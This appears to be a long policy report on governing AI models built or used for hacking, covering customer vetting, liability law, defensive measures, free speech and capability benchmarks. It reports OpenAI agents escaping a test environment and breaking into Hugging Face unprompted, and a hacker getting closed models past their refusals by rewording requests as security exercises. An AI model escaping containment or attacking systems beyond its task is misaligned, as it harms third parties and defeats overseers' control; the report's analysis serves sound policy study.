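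In private delivery, the contractor knows who the customer is, unless the sale goes through a middleman. But a government agency decides under its own country's law whom it may hack, and it will rarely show a foreign contractor its list of targets. The contractor therefore has to judge the agency by its record and the courts that supervise it, as spyware companies have long claimed to do. If the contractor misjudges the agency, it can withhold only updates and support.

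### Small defenders, forged papers and resale

Strict vetting favours organisations that have lawyers and paperwork. O'Shei (2026), in *Gating GPT-6 Cyber buys time but shifts the risk*, argues that large companies get a head start over the independent maintainers of the open-source software those companies depend on. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) argues more broadly for giving defenders offensive AI, since penetration testers have always needed to attack systems to protect them.

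Even a good check could turn away more honest people than criminals. Suppose 10,000 people apply for access and 100 of them are criminals. A check that stops 90% of criminals and wrongly rejects 5% of honest applicants will turn away 90 criminals and 495 honest people, and it will still admit 10 criminals. These rates are invented, but when criminals are rare among applicants, most of the people rejected will usually be honest. Volunteers without a company behind them will probably be rejected more often than other honest applicants.

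The labs have partly answered this. OpenAI accepts individuals as well as companies and offers defenders $1 billion in credits, according to OpenAI's *Daybreak*. Small sellers could rely on someone else's checks. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre runs a scheme to assure companies that simulate attacks, described in *Cyber Adversary Simulation (CyAS)*. A seller could accept membership as evidence that a testing firm is genuine. A lone maintainer would still need another route, perhaps a public record of fixing bugs.

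Forged permission is easier to handle when the target is a live system, because the seller can contact the owner directly and let the permission expire when the test ends. For downloadable software, the seller could reserve exploit-writing for customers with an established record and limit new customers to finding and fixing flaws. This would frustrate some good researchers, and a patient criminal could build up a record first.

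Resale weakens vetting because the seller may never meet the person who uses the model. Since June 2026, OpenAI has allowed a form of resale by letting approved security vendors build its models into products for their own customers, according to Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026). This spreads access to small businesses that would never apply for it directly, but it leaves much of the vetting to the vendors. A seller that hosts the model can require each vendor to identify its customers and can cut off a vendor that refuses. A seller that hands over the weights could put a slightly different, traceable pattern in each copy. It might then be able to identify who leaked a copy, if it can examine that copy and nobody has removed the pattern with further training.

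Sellers that vet customers also risk losing business to those that don't. Cosine already seeks customers the labs don't serve, and a less scrupulous start-up could sell to those Cosine refuses. As long as vetting is voluntary, a firm that fails one seller's checks can keep applying until it finds a seller that doesn't vet its customers.

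## The case for making developers and sellers liable

Careless sellers of hacking models currently face few consequences. Supporters of liability argue that people who profit from these models should pay for harm they could have foreseen, and should face prosecution if they meant to help criminals. Liability can apply to start-ups as much as to frontier labs, and it does not require officials to measure a model's hacking ability before release. But a victim has to find a defendant, prove a case and hope that the defendant can pay.

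Suppose a hobbyist takes a large lab's open-weight model, trains it to write exploits, removes its refusals and uploads the new weights for free. A volunteer publishes a free harness that lets any model scan networks and run attacks. An intruder downloads both, rents a server and breaks into a hospital through a flaw in its remote-access software. The hospital loses its records and cancels operations for two weeks, and a patient whose surgery is delayed suffers a permanent injury. The police never identify the intruder, so the hospital and the patient look for someone else to hold responsible.

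### Criminal law on hacking tools

Criminal law can punish a toolmaker before any attack happens. Article 6 of the main treaty, the Budapest Convention of 2001, requires member states to punish people who make, sell, distribute or possess certain programs (Council of Europe, *Convention on Cybercrime*, 2025). The program must be "designed or adapted primarily" for offences such as breaking into or sabotaging computers, and the person must intend it to be used for one of them. States may opt out of most of the article.

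The drafters argued at length about tools with both lawful and criminal uses. Covering only programs built exclusively for crime would have made the offence nearly impossible to prove, while covering every program would have made guilt depend entirely on the defendant's intent. They settled on programs built "primarily" for crime, and said in their commentary that they expected this to exclude most dual-use tools. The article also exempts tools for authorised testing.

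Post-training adapts a model in the ordinary sense of the word, so the article can cover a modified model. The model's main purpose is harder to prove, because one made for lawful penetration tests and one made for criminals may have the same capabilities. Prosecutors would have to look at the training examples, the advertising and what the maker told customers. Cosine sells ArgusRed's attack mode to businesses as a way to test their own systems. A seller who offered the same weights on a criminal forum as a way to steal bank logins would show criminal intent, but could still argue that the weights were primarily a testing tool. Prosecutors could then use Article 11, on aiding and abetting, which doesn't depend on what the model was designed for.

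Article 7 of EU Directive 2013/40 largely repeats the convention's two conditions, but it doesn't require states to punish possession. Section 3A of Britain's Computer Misuse Act is broader because it has no design test. The official text, *Computer misuse offences*, makes it an offence to make, adapt or supply any "article" intending it for use in hacking, or to supply one believing that it is "likely to be used" that way. The maximum sentence is two years. An article can be any program or electronic data, so a British court would not have to decide, as export officials do, whether weights are software.

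It is less clear what "likely" means for a file that anyone can copy. Suppose 10,000 people download the hobbyist's model, and each has a one-in-2,000 chance of using it in a crime. Any one of them is very unlikely to misuse it, but the chance that at least one will is

1 − (1 − 1/2,000)^10,000 ≈ 99.3%.

The hobbyist is probably safe if the "article" is a single copy. If it is the model as a whole, publishing almost any popular hacking tool could be a crime, including tools that defenders rely on. Prosecutors must also prove what the hobbyist believed. Kindo's head of product acknowledged that adversaries could use WhiteRabbitNeo, but that is not the same as believing that they probably would.

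The main US hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), has no comparable offence of making hacking software. Prosecutors instead charge the maker with aiding and abetting customers' break-ins, which requires an intent to help, or with conspiracy, which requires an agreement. Taylor Huddleston of Arkansas wrote NanoCore, a program for controlling computers remotely, which has many lawful uses, and sold it on a hacking forum. In 2017 Huddleston pleaded guilty to aiding and abetting computer intrusions, admitted knowing that some buyers had malicious plans, and later received a 33-month prison sentence.

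US prosecutors also pursue people who supply services to hackers. Law360's *'Bulletproof Hosting' Providers Indicted For Aiding Hacks* reports on charges against three Russians and their hosting businesses over attacks on banks, hospitals and other targets that caused more than $62 million in losses. "Bulletproof" hosts rent out servers and ignore complaints about what customers do with them.

The hobbyist and the harness builder had no dealings with the intruder. Unless their messages or advertising show that they wanted to help criminals, a case against them under the CFAA or the Budapest rules would probably fail for lack of intent. In Britain, the outcome might depend on how a court interpreted "likely".

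Intent is even harder to prove when an AI agent chooses its own target. In 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, although nobody had told them to. The law professor Paul Ohm told a Senate hearing that reports of the incident would read like a confession if "OpenAI employee" replaced "AI agent" (Johnson, 2026, *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*). Leonard Bailey, who used to head a cybersecurity unit at the Justice Department, would still not bring CFAA charges under the present law, which requires prosecutors to prove that the defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorised. The lawyer Elimu Kajunju replies that companies can't plead ignorance after several such incidents. That argument seems stronger against a company that sells an attack tool knowing that it sometimes goes beyond the agreed targets, though knowing about a general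 risk is still different from knowing about a particular break-in.

### Negligence

In a negligence case, the victim must show that the defendant owed them a duty of care, acted carelessly and thereby caused a kind of damage that the law compensates. The victim doesn't have to prove that the defendant wanted a crime to happen. Details vary by country, but English and American courts broadly share these requirements.

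Anyone who trains a model to write exploits and removes its refusals can predict that some users will attack somebody, but courts don't usually hold people responsible for a stranger's deliberate crime just because they could foresee it. Most exceptions involve some control over the wrongdoer or the source of danger. In *Home Office v Dorset Yacht* (1970), young offenders escaped while their guards were in bed and damaged a yacht. Britain's highest court held that the government could owe the yacht's owner a duty of care because the guards had custody of the offenders. A hobbyist who trains a hacking model has no such control over an intruder who uses it.

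A court might still decide that the hobbyist created a new danger by releasing the model. The hospital would then have to show that the attack would not have happened without that model. The hobbyist's lawyers would argue that the intruder could have used many others, and this defence gets stronger as the number of substitutes grows. The hospital may not even know which model the intruder chose, because its records show the commands that arrived but not what wrote them. A court could also find that the intruder's crime broke the chain of causation, though this is less likely if the risk of such a crime is what made the release careless.

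The hospital may recover little even if it proves causation. Courts often refuse compensation for purely financial losses, such as lost income from cancelled operations, when the two sides have no contract. The patient's physical injury is a stronger basis for a claim, but the patient might do better to sue the hospital if it knew about the flaw and failed to repair it.

Several proposals in Congress would establish a duty by statute, so that victims need not persuade a court to recognise one:

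- Senator Marsha Blackburn's draft would require AI developers and deployers to prevent foreseeable harm, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026).
- Senate negotiators were working on another duty of care in September, in a draft that would also override state AI laws, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.
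- Representative Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers when agents cause harm, according to Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*.

According to Hashim and colleagues, the SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. This rule would fit the Hugging Face break-in better than the hospital case, in which a hobbyist, not a frontier lab, had modified the model and it did what its user asked. The announcement from Rep. Sara Jacobs's office emphasises civil penalties, which normally go to the government and not to victims, but states could still give victims broader rights to sue.

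### Product liability

Under product liability, the victim must prove that a product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but not that anyone was careless. The European Union's *Directive 2024/2853* (2024) replaces rules from 1985. Member states must apply it in national law by 9 December 2026, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*. The directive covers products that reach the market after that date, so hacking models already on sale by then will stay under the old rules.

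Under the EU's Product Liability Directive, software is a product whether it runs on the customer's machine or in the cloud, and AI providers are treated as manufacturers. The directive does not count information or "the mere source code of software" as products. A developer could argue that model weights are only information, but this argument looks weak because the weights determine what the running system does.

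The directive compensates only natural persons, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*, so the hospital can't use it to recover its own losses. The patient can claim for the injury, but the rules exclude free and open-source software developed or supplied outside commercial activity, according to the European Parliament's *New Product Liability Directive*. This exclusion probably protects the hobbyist and the harness builder.

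Software doesn't qualify for the exemption just because it costs nothing. Supplying it in exchange for personal data can count as commercial activity, according to a chart by the privacy professionals' association IAPP (2024). A restrictive licence like Deep Hat's could also jeopardise the exemption, because free software licences normally allow use for any purpose.

The large lab that published the base model has a different defence, which is that it can blame the hobbyist who modified it. Under the directive, someone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then supplies it becomes a manufacturer. But the free-software exemption protects the hobbyist, so the patient may end up with no manufacturer to sue.

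If the hobbyist had sold the model, the patient would still have to prove a defect. Because a hacking model that writes a working exploit has done what its maker promised, the patient would have to persuade a court that the public is entitled to expect safeguards in it. The maker of the remote-access software may be an easier target, because a flaw in that software let the intruder in. The directive does not let a manufacturer reduce its liability on the grounds that a third party, here the intruder, also contributed to the damage by exploiting the flaw.

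US product liability for AI is less settled. The campaign group Future of Life Institute (2026) has published a model state bill under which a frontier developer remains the manufacturer unless someone else "substantially and unforeseeably" alters the model. Labs can easily foresee that users will train away refusals, so the lab might remain liable after the hobbyist's changes. The bill would also allow joint and several liability, which lets a victim collect the full amount from any one responsible party. A second bill from the institute would make frontier developers pay for catastrophic harm without proof of negligence or a defect. Both bills cover only frontier models, so they would not apply to a lab that published a smaller base model.

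| Possible defendant | Most promising claim | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Hobbyist | Negligence towards the patient | No control over the intruder, and many substitute models |
| Harness builder | Negligence towards the patient | The same, and the harness also has lawful uses |
| Publisher of the base model | Product liability | The hobbyist changed the model later |
| Repository | Negligence, if it ignored a warning | The intruder could have found a copy elsewhere |
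| Company that rented out the server | Negligence, or aiding and abetting if it knew | It probably noticed nothing unusual |
| Maker of the remote-access software | EU product liability | The patient must prove that the flaw amounts to a defect |
| Hospital | Negligence towards the patient | The patient must show that reasonable security would have stopped the attack |

### The harness builder's missing role

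A harness is software, so product liability can apply when someone sells one, but the AI Act has no obvious category for its builder. In *Restricting the Model, Missing the System*, Riegler, Schwall and colleagues (2026) argue that responsibility should follow control. In their tests, a small model alone could trigger none of nine planted flaws but found all nine as part of a full harness, so they want the harness builder to assess what the whole system can do.

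They find the same principle in existing EU law. Under the AI Act, a company that substantially modifies a high-risk system takes on the provider's duties. The Cyber Resilience Act, which sets security rules for digital products, requires manufacturers to check the components they use, including free ones. The liability directive treats some of those who modify a product as its manufacturers.

None of the AI Act's roles (provider, deployer, importer and distributor) clearly fits a harness builder. The builder didn't make the model, and may use the harness internally without putting anything on the market. The rule on modifying high-risk systems covers systems that were already high-risk, and it is doubtful that a general-purpose open model counts as one. Building a harness also uses no training compute, so the builder can't become a provider under the Commission's one-third test.

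Riegler and colleagues think the publisher of the base model can't do the whole assessment, because someone with a better harness may get more out of the same weights than the publisher's tests did. They still want publishers to disclose how they tested a model, to treat the capability they measured as a minimum, and to test open models especially carefully before release.

The proposal covers only assessment. It places a duty on people who report or rely on capability figures, since criminals would ignore it, and it doesn't create a new kind of liability or say who should pay for an attack. It would therefore not give the hospital anyone to sue. The volunteer in the example controlled the harness's design but lost control over its use by publishing it. Holding the volunteer liable for the intruder's attack would need a justification other than control.

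An assessment could still matter in court, because a builder who tests a harness and finds that it can break into hospital systems has created evidence that harm from such break-ins was foreseeable. Unless the law requires testing, a cautious lawyer might therefore advise the builder not to test.

The Cyber Resilience Act wouldn't fill this gap for free harnesses either. The European Commission says the Act covers free and open-source software only when someone supplies it in the course of a commercial activity.

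### When there is a seller

The hospital's chances improve if the intruder used a hosted service. The service's operator resembles the guards in *Dorset Yacht* more than the hobbyist does, because it can notice an attack and cut off the customer. If the operator ignored a warning, the hospital has evidence of carelessness, and a British prosecutor has evidence that the operator believed a crime was likely. The operator's logs might also prove which model wrote the exploit, but an operator that fears lawsuits could keep fewer logs unless the law requires them. Contract terms that make the customer solely responsible, like those of the first WhiteRabbitNeo release, wouldn't bind the hospital, because it never agreed to them.

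When a contractor privately delivers a model to a foreign government, victims may struggle to prove that this government attacked them. Courts generally give foreign governments immunity, but the seller may not share it. The spyware company NSO Group claimed immunity when WhatsApp sued it, and the courts rejected the claim. Prosecuting the contractor would also be difficult if the government's own law authorised the hacking.

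### Defendants who can't pay and researchers who stop publishing

Many makers of hacking models have few assets. Suppose a start-up is worth $2 million, and each year there is a 1% chance that it will be liable for an attack that does $100 million of damage. The average harm is $1 million a year. But the owners can lose only the company, so their average loss is 1% of $2 million, or $20,000 a year. A purely selfish owner would not spend more than that on preventing the attack, even if $100,000 of extra vetting would stop it.

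Compulsory insurance is the usual reply. If the start-up had to insure itself for $100 million, the premium would have to cover about $1 million of expected damage, plus the insurer's costs. The insurer would also have a reason to demand customer vetting, limits on targets and good logs, and to charge less to companies that had them. Insurers would find the risk hard to price, though, because they have little claims history and one new exploit could hit many organisations at once. They also commonly refuse to cover deliberate crimes by the policyholder.

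Insurance does nothing about sellers who hide their identities or live where courts can't reach them. It also doesn't suit hobbyists, who earn nothing from their models. *The Open-Weight Paradox* notes that liability gives commercial actors an incentive but does not address non-commercial misuse.

Broader liability might deter honest researchers more than criminals. An academic group that publishes a model like RedShell earns little from it, so even a small risk of an expensive lawsuit could persuade it to keep the weights private. The US Justice Department has moved away from prosecuting good-faith security research, according to Johnson, but that policy doesn't stop a hospital from suing.

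Safe harbours would protect developers who meet certain conditions. The RISE Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in 2025, offers AI developers a liability shield if they disclose information about a model's training and specifications, according to VentureBeat (2025). The Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026) would protect frontier developers from liability for critical harms if they did not act intentionally or recklessly and had published a safety protocol and a transparency report. The Federation of American Scientists has published a proposal to protect research on generative AI platforms.

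These conditions would be too lenient for a company that sells exploits, because publishing a safety protocol doesn't stop a criminal from buying access. The company's protection from liability could instead depend on confirming permission for each target and acting on warnings. Researchers could face lighter conditions, such as reporting new flaws to the software's maintainers and giving them time to publish a fix before releasing a model that can exploit those flaws.

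## The case for leaving the tools alone and strengthening defence

Some security specialists oppose any restrictions on hacking models. They argue that attackers and defenders need the same skills, that attackers will get capable models whatever governments do, and that only law-abiding people comply with controls. They want governments to concentrate on getting flaws fixed, having software designed more securely and prosecuting attackers. Fixing a flaw shuts out every attacker who relied on it, so nobody has to work out who made a model, how well it hacks or which law covers it.

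### The same skills on both sides

Security researchers made the first of these points in 2015, when they protested against a draft US export rule, and AI has since provided new evidence for it. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, describes a hacker who used two closed models, Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2, to break into at least 14 companies. The security group OALABS Research obtained the hacker's working files. The hacker's instructions were often vague, and the models filled the gaps by researching exposed services, writing exploits and collecting data.

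The hacker presented all this as an authorised security exercise. In more than 1,000 sessions, GPT-5.2 flagged one breach of its usage rules and Opus 4.5 flagged nine. The hacker got past each objection by rewording the request. Uren concludes that nobody can tell legitimate security work from crime without knowing what the user intends.

Terry Yue Zhuo and three co-authors argue in *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* that defenders have to train their own attacking agents, because tools that only detect flaws are poor at predicting which ones an attacker will use. For example, an agent that attacks a copy of a company's network can show which flaws would let an attacker reach the customer database.

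But defenders can use these skills without giving everyone an attack tool. Zhuo and colleagues propose confining attacking agents to audited cyber ranges, which are isolated replicas of real networks. Developers would measure each version's hacking skill before deciding where it could run and who could have it. They would then use records of its attacks to train other agents that only detect and repair flaws, and release those widely. This is an argument for building offensive models under stricter control than most small makers now accept. For example, bebrws, who put a hacking model in a public repository, would have broken nearly all of these rules.

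### Attackers will have the models anyway

Open-weight models trail the best closed ones by only months. Uren thinks the hacker who attacked 14 companies could now automate just as much of the work with Qwen 3.6 running on a local machine. Uren argues that governments should prepare for a world in which everyone has a model as strong as Anthropic's Mythos 5 on a desktop computer, and that keeping such models from criminals is "an unwinnable battle".

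In *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, Saxe (2026) says that attackers can fine-tune open models to make them better at hacking. Saxe sees this as a reason to give defenders the best tools quickly. Defenders outnumber attackers, own far more chips and can test their software before releasing it. Saxe also notes that AI has been able to help with social engineering (tricking people into giving access) for several years but has not transformed how attackers work. Zhuo and colleagues are more pessimistic, citing research suggesting that AI agents will help attackers more.

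The best reply comes from the blogger thezvi, who argues in *The Once And Future Fable #5* that defenders need a better model than attackers have, and need it first. If both sides get the same model on the same day, attackers can do a lot of damage before defenders finish patching.

A simple example shows why. When a software maker releases a fix, attackers can compare the old and new versions to find the flaw. Suppose half of the program's users install the fix within 30 days, half of the rest in the next 30, and so on. If attackers need 20 days to write an exploit, the share of users still exposed when attacks begin is

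2^(−20/30) ≈ 63%.

If a hacking model cuts the attackers' work to two days, about 95% of users are still exposed when the attackers finish. To bring that back down to 63%, users would have to patch ten times as fast, with half of them installing the fix within three days. Few organisations could manage that soon, so keeping the best models from most criminals for even a year could prevent real harm, if defenders use that year to speed up patching.

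### Controls and the people who ignore them

The sellers of WormGPT 4 won't apply for a licence or follow a voluntary code that asks them to vet their customers. In *The Open-Weight Paradox*, Vinicius Santana Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, argues that restrictions without a supervised alternative push people towards services that nobody monitors. Gomes cites a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of controlled Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025. In a survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, 69% said that their organisations suspected or had evidence that employees were using prohibited AI tools.

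These examples show that some people get around the controls, but they don't show how many chips or users the controls stopped. The claim also doesn't account for the fact that criminals need to rent chips from companies that obey the law. Saxe expects attackers to avoid relying on closed models because the labs' security teams will monitor and block them. If he is right, a control would be affecting people who never intended to comply. Uren's example suggests that this monitoring has large gaps.

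Gomes also wants some control, but would move it into the hardware, with chips that can prove what they are running and limits on computing power for jobs that don't provide such proof. An international body, loosely modelled on the one that inspects nuclear facilities, would oversee the system. This would be far more intrusive than asking Cosine to vet its customers. Replacing older chips would also take years, and a limit high enough to spare ordinary users would probably miss a training run as small as bebrws's.

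The technology industry's open letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), makes a more moderate case. It concedes that developers can't control weights after releasing them and that modified versions are hard to trace. It still opposes banning open models, arguing that defenders need capabilities comparable to the attackers' and that a few closed models would become single points of failure. It asks the government to avoid "premature restrictions" and to address proven harms.

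Many of the letter's signatories have a commercial interest in the outcome, including depthfirst and Kindo, which make security models, and Featherless, which hosts them. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* noted that none of the first signatories sold access to a closed frontier model, though OpenAI and Google signed later. Anthropic did not sign. In its own statement, it warned of misuse in cyberattacks but denied ever having advocated a ban on open weights (Willison, 2026, *Open letters about AI development*).

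### The Hugging Face investigation

Advocates of open access often cite a July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, the model repository. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the intruder used a malicious dataset to run code on one of the company's machines, collected credentials and moved through several internal clusters over a weekend. OpenAI (2026) later acknowledged that the intruder was the group of AI agents that had escaped from its test environment.

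After Hugging Face's AI-assisted monitoring detected the break-in, the company's investigators wanted AI agents to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events to reconstruct the attack, list the stolen credentials and separate real damage from decoys. They first tried closed frontier models, including Claude Opus and Fable, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*. The providers' filters blocked the requests because the log was full of attack commands and exploit code.

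The investigators switched to Z.ai's open GLM-5.2 and ran it on Hugging Face's own machines. They did in hours what would usually take days, and the credentials in the log never left the company.

Ondrejka (2026), in *The White House Is Right on AI. Now Let Defenders Use It*, uses Hugging Face's experience to argue for wider access. That experience is good evidence that a provider's filters can hinder a defender in an emergency. Hugging Face advises others to vet a capable model and have it ready on their own hardware before an attack, but says its experience is not an argument against safeguards on hosted models.

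The case is much weaker evidence about specialised hacking models, because GLM-5.2 is a general model and the investigators used it to read logs. A rule aimed at models post-trained to write exploits would probably not have affected the investigators, although a ban on Chinese models would have. Controls on small makers would not have stopped the intruder, because it ran on a frontier lab's closed models.

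OpenAI admitted Hugging Face to its Trusted Access for Cyber programme after the break-in. Earlier membership might have let the investigators use a closed model with fewer blocks, but they would still have had to send stolen credentials to another company, possibly the one whose models had stolen them. For organisations that can't run a large model themselves, approved access to a hosted one may be the only realistic option, but they need to arrange it before they are attacked.

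### Patching, secure design and prosecution

On 22 June 2026 the heads of the Five Eyes cyber security agencies (Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States) issued a joint call to action, *The AI shift in cyber risk*. They warned business leaders that AI would transform attack and defence within months, and recommended five steps, none of them new.

| Step | How it helps against an attacker with a hacking model |
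|---|---|
| Reduce the attack surface | The attacker can't directly reach systems that are off the internet |
| Patch faster | Known flaws close before the attacker can use them |
| Deal with unsupported systems | Fewer machines have flaws that nobody will ever fix |
| Strengthen identity and access controls | A stolen password or key opens less |
| Prepare for incidents | Staff can contain the break-ins that still happen |

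The fourth step matters because patching doesn't help against every attack. No software update would have stopped Cogent's VR-1 from using an exposed key. The agencies also want software makers to build security into their designs and sell products with safe default settings. In *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability*, Schneier (2026) called the advice excellent. Several security professionals in Johnson's (2026) *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable* similarly argued that established controls can contain most of the danger, though some also criticised the lack of federal oversight.

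Uren reads the call to action as a sign that governments can no longer keep hacking capability away from criminals. The agencies didn't say that in their statement, which addressed company leaders and took no position on restricting models. Two American agencies signed it ten days after the Commerce Department's letter led Anthropic to switch off Mythos 5 and Fable 5, so the US government was evidently pursuing restriction and stronger defence at once.

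#### Making attacks unprofitable

Better defence can be useful even if it doesn't stop every attack. Zhuo and colleagues point out that criminals can fail most of the time and still make money if each attempt is cheap. An attack is profitable on average when its chance of success multiplied by the proceeds exceeds its cost.

Suppose a tailored attack on a small firm costs $5,000 in skilled labour and has a 20% chance of yielding $10,000. It brings in $2,000 on average, so a sensible criminal leaves the firm alone. An AI agent might succeed only 2% of the time but cost $50 per attempt. Each attempt then brings in $200 on average, which makes the firm worth attacking. If stronger logins and faster patching cut the success rate to 0.4%, the average falls to $40 and the attack loses money again.

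These invented figures also show how the advantage could disappear. If an attempt's cost falls to $5, the firm has to keep the success rate below 0.05%. Controls that make hacking models more expensive or harder to obtain would reduce how much the firm has to do alone.

#### Systems that nobody can patch quickly

Many organisations can't follow the advice fast enough. The agencies acknowledge that operational systems, such as those that run industrial machinery, often go a long time between updates. Zhuo and colleagues worry about embedded devices and obscure web services that hardly anyone maintains. Attackers used to ignore many of these because each took too much work to break into. Owners can isolate some of them, but a hospital device that has to share patient records can't go offline.

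Tews (2026) observes in *Is AI Moving Too Quickly for Cybersecurity?* that AI also finds flaws faster than people repair them. Researchers used GPT-6 Cyber to develop exploits for 948 Linux flaws, and someone must write, test and distribute a fix for each one. In June 2026, OpenAI and the security firm Trail of Bits started Patch the Planet, a programme to help improve the security of open-source software.

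Patching helps least against a government that has privately bought a hacking model and uses it to find zero-days. A journalist can keep a phone fully updated and still be vulnerable. Secure design and monitoring may help, but a private person has little influence over how a phone is designed and few resources to monitor it.

#### Prosecuting the attackers

Prosecution targets harmful conduct and leaves honest toolmakers alone, but the police have to keep repeating the work. In June 2026 Operation Endgame, an international police campaign, took down 106 servers and domains belonging to SocGholish, a network that spread malware through fake software updates. Dutch police also cleaned 14,971 infected websites. Uren notes that three services disrupted in earlier rounds returned within about six months, and compares the work to mowing a lawn. Even so, the disruption forced criminals to spend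 time and money on new tools.

AI may make some attackers easier to catch. The hacker who attacked 14 companies edited a CV on a compromised server, revealing a full name, a LinkedIn profile and a home in Addis Ababa. If AI lets a larger number of careless people attack companies, the police will have more evidence but also more suspects, many of them abroad.

Uren no longer seems to see defence as the only useful response. In *Chipping Away at Chinese AI Risks* (2026), Uren welcomed a proposed US bill as a sensible way to slightly reduce the danger from widely available hacking models.

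### Code, weights and free speech

Opponents of restrictions in the United States also have a constitutional argument. The First Amendment protects speech, and American courts are especially suspicious of prior restraint, which means requiring official permission before someone speaks or publishes. If model weights are speech, requiring a licence to publish them could be unconstitutional.

The argument dates from disputes over encryption in the 1990s. Daniel Bernstein, then a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish the source code of an encryption program, and officials said he needed an export licence. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), a federal appeals panel ruled for him two to one. The majority reasoned that cryptographers use source code to explain ideas to each other. It found that the licensing rules were an unlawful prior restraint because they gave officials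 too much discretion and applicants too little recourse to the courts. The court then withdrew the opinion so that more judges could rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules before they did. The opinion is therefore not binding, though it remains influential.

*Junger v. Daley* (2000) concerned a law professor who wanted to post encryption programs online for a course. Another appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code even though a computer can run it. But it allowed the government to regulate what code does if the rule serves an important interest unrelated to suppressing ideas and restricts no more speech than necessary. The court sent the case back without deciding whether the export rules met this test. A year later, in *Universal City Studios v. Corley*, a third appeals court treated code as speech but still upheld an order against posting a program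 that unlocked DVDs.

These cases are difficult to apply to weights because nobody can follow an argument by reading a trillion numbers, as people can by reading source code. Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, argues that weights mainly function as instructions for machines. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* adds that a law against distributing dangerous weights would target what the weights do, and that courts have repeatedly upheld such limits even for source code. Another Lawfare article disagrees, arguing that language models are models of human expression and have a clear claim to protection as "pure speech". If so, the government would have to show a compelling reason for any restriction and use the narrowest means available.

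The first view seems more persuasive for a model whose main purpose is to break into computers. But the contest write-ups that Cosine used for training are explanations written by people for other people, so a law against publishing them would face a much stronger objection than a law against publishing the finished weights.

Vagle proposes that any licensing system for weights should include First Amendment protections, whether or not weights turn out to be speech. The classic protections come from *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case, which requires the censor to decide quickly, go to court promptly to uphold a ban and prove there that the ban is justified. Other cases require clear standards that limit officials' discretion.

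Congress could meet these requirements for hacking models by giving officials 30 days to test a model against a published measure of skill, and allowing its release unless they persuaded a judge to block it. Officials would need a reliable test and enough staff to run it on time. The system would matter most to developers like bebrws, who offer their weights to the public and so have the strongest claim to be publishing something. A contractor that secretly delivers a model to one government would have a much weaker claim.

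## How capable these models are and what attackers use

An official with 30 days to test a hacking model would first have to decide what to test. If small companies add most of the model's hacking skill through post-training, rules for those companies could reduce the danger. If the skill comes mostly from the base model, rules for its publisher would matter more. If much of it comes from the harness, an intruder can attach a free harness to the cheapest model.

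Laboratory studies give some support to all three answers. In the real attacks described below, however, every model that investigators have named is a general-purpose one.

### How far open models trail closed ones

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) compared the hacking skills of open and closed general models in July 2026. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* covers 70 short tasks in areas such as finding flaws, exploiting websites and breaking encryption. The easiest 18 suit a technical person with little security experience, and the hardest eight usually need an expert with more than ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task.

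GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex. DeepSeek's V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

AISI also had the models attack a simulated company network with about 20 machines. A complete attack takes 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got about as far on average as Opus 4.5, which is nearly seven months older. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled. V4-Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not the best closed model of its time. AISI estimates that open models lag closed ones by four to seven months overall, down from six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025.

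An open model that is a few months behind the frontier can still fail to finish an attack that a frontier model completes. According to Riegler and colleagues, Anthropic's Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026, was the first model to finish all 32 steps, which it did in three of ten attempts. If the lag stayed the same, an open model would have matched it between August and November. But AISI warns that its results don't predict whether open models will repeat that jump. It planned to run the same tests on Kimi K3 once Moonshot released the weights.

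The simulated network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so real attacks on well-protected companies should be harder. But AISI didn't tune its setup to get the most out of the open models, which an attacker might do.

The open models were also much cheaper to run at advertised prices.

| Test | Closed model | Open model |
|---|---|---|
| One long run on the simulated network | Opus 4.6, $85 | GLM-5.2, $46 |
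| The same | Opus 4.5, $85 | V4-Pro, $1.19 |
| Average short task that both models always solved | Opus 4.6, $15.17 | GLM-5.2, $6.12 |
| The same | Opus 4.5, $12.50 | V4-Pro, $0.28 |

For the price of one Opus run, an attacker could buy about 71 runs of V4-Pro. Suppose each run had an independent 5% chance of success. The chance that at least one of them succeeds would be

1 − 0.95^71 ≈ 97%.

Running the cheap model 71 times only works if it can sometimes do every step of the attack. If it lacks a skill that the attack needs, all 71 runs will fail. AISI can't tell from its results whether models stall because they lack hacking skill or because they lose track of a long task.

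XBOW, which sells automated penetration testing, thinks cheap models have recently become good enough for this kind of repetition. Its head of AI, Albert Ziegler, said in *AI's 'middle class' has gotten dramatically better at hacking* (Johnson, 2026) that half a year earlier an open model would get lost in a long, complex task. He said users can now give such models more time and sometimes outperform a frontier model for less money.

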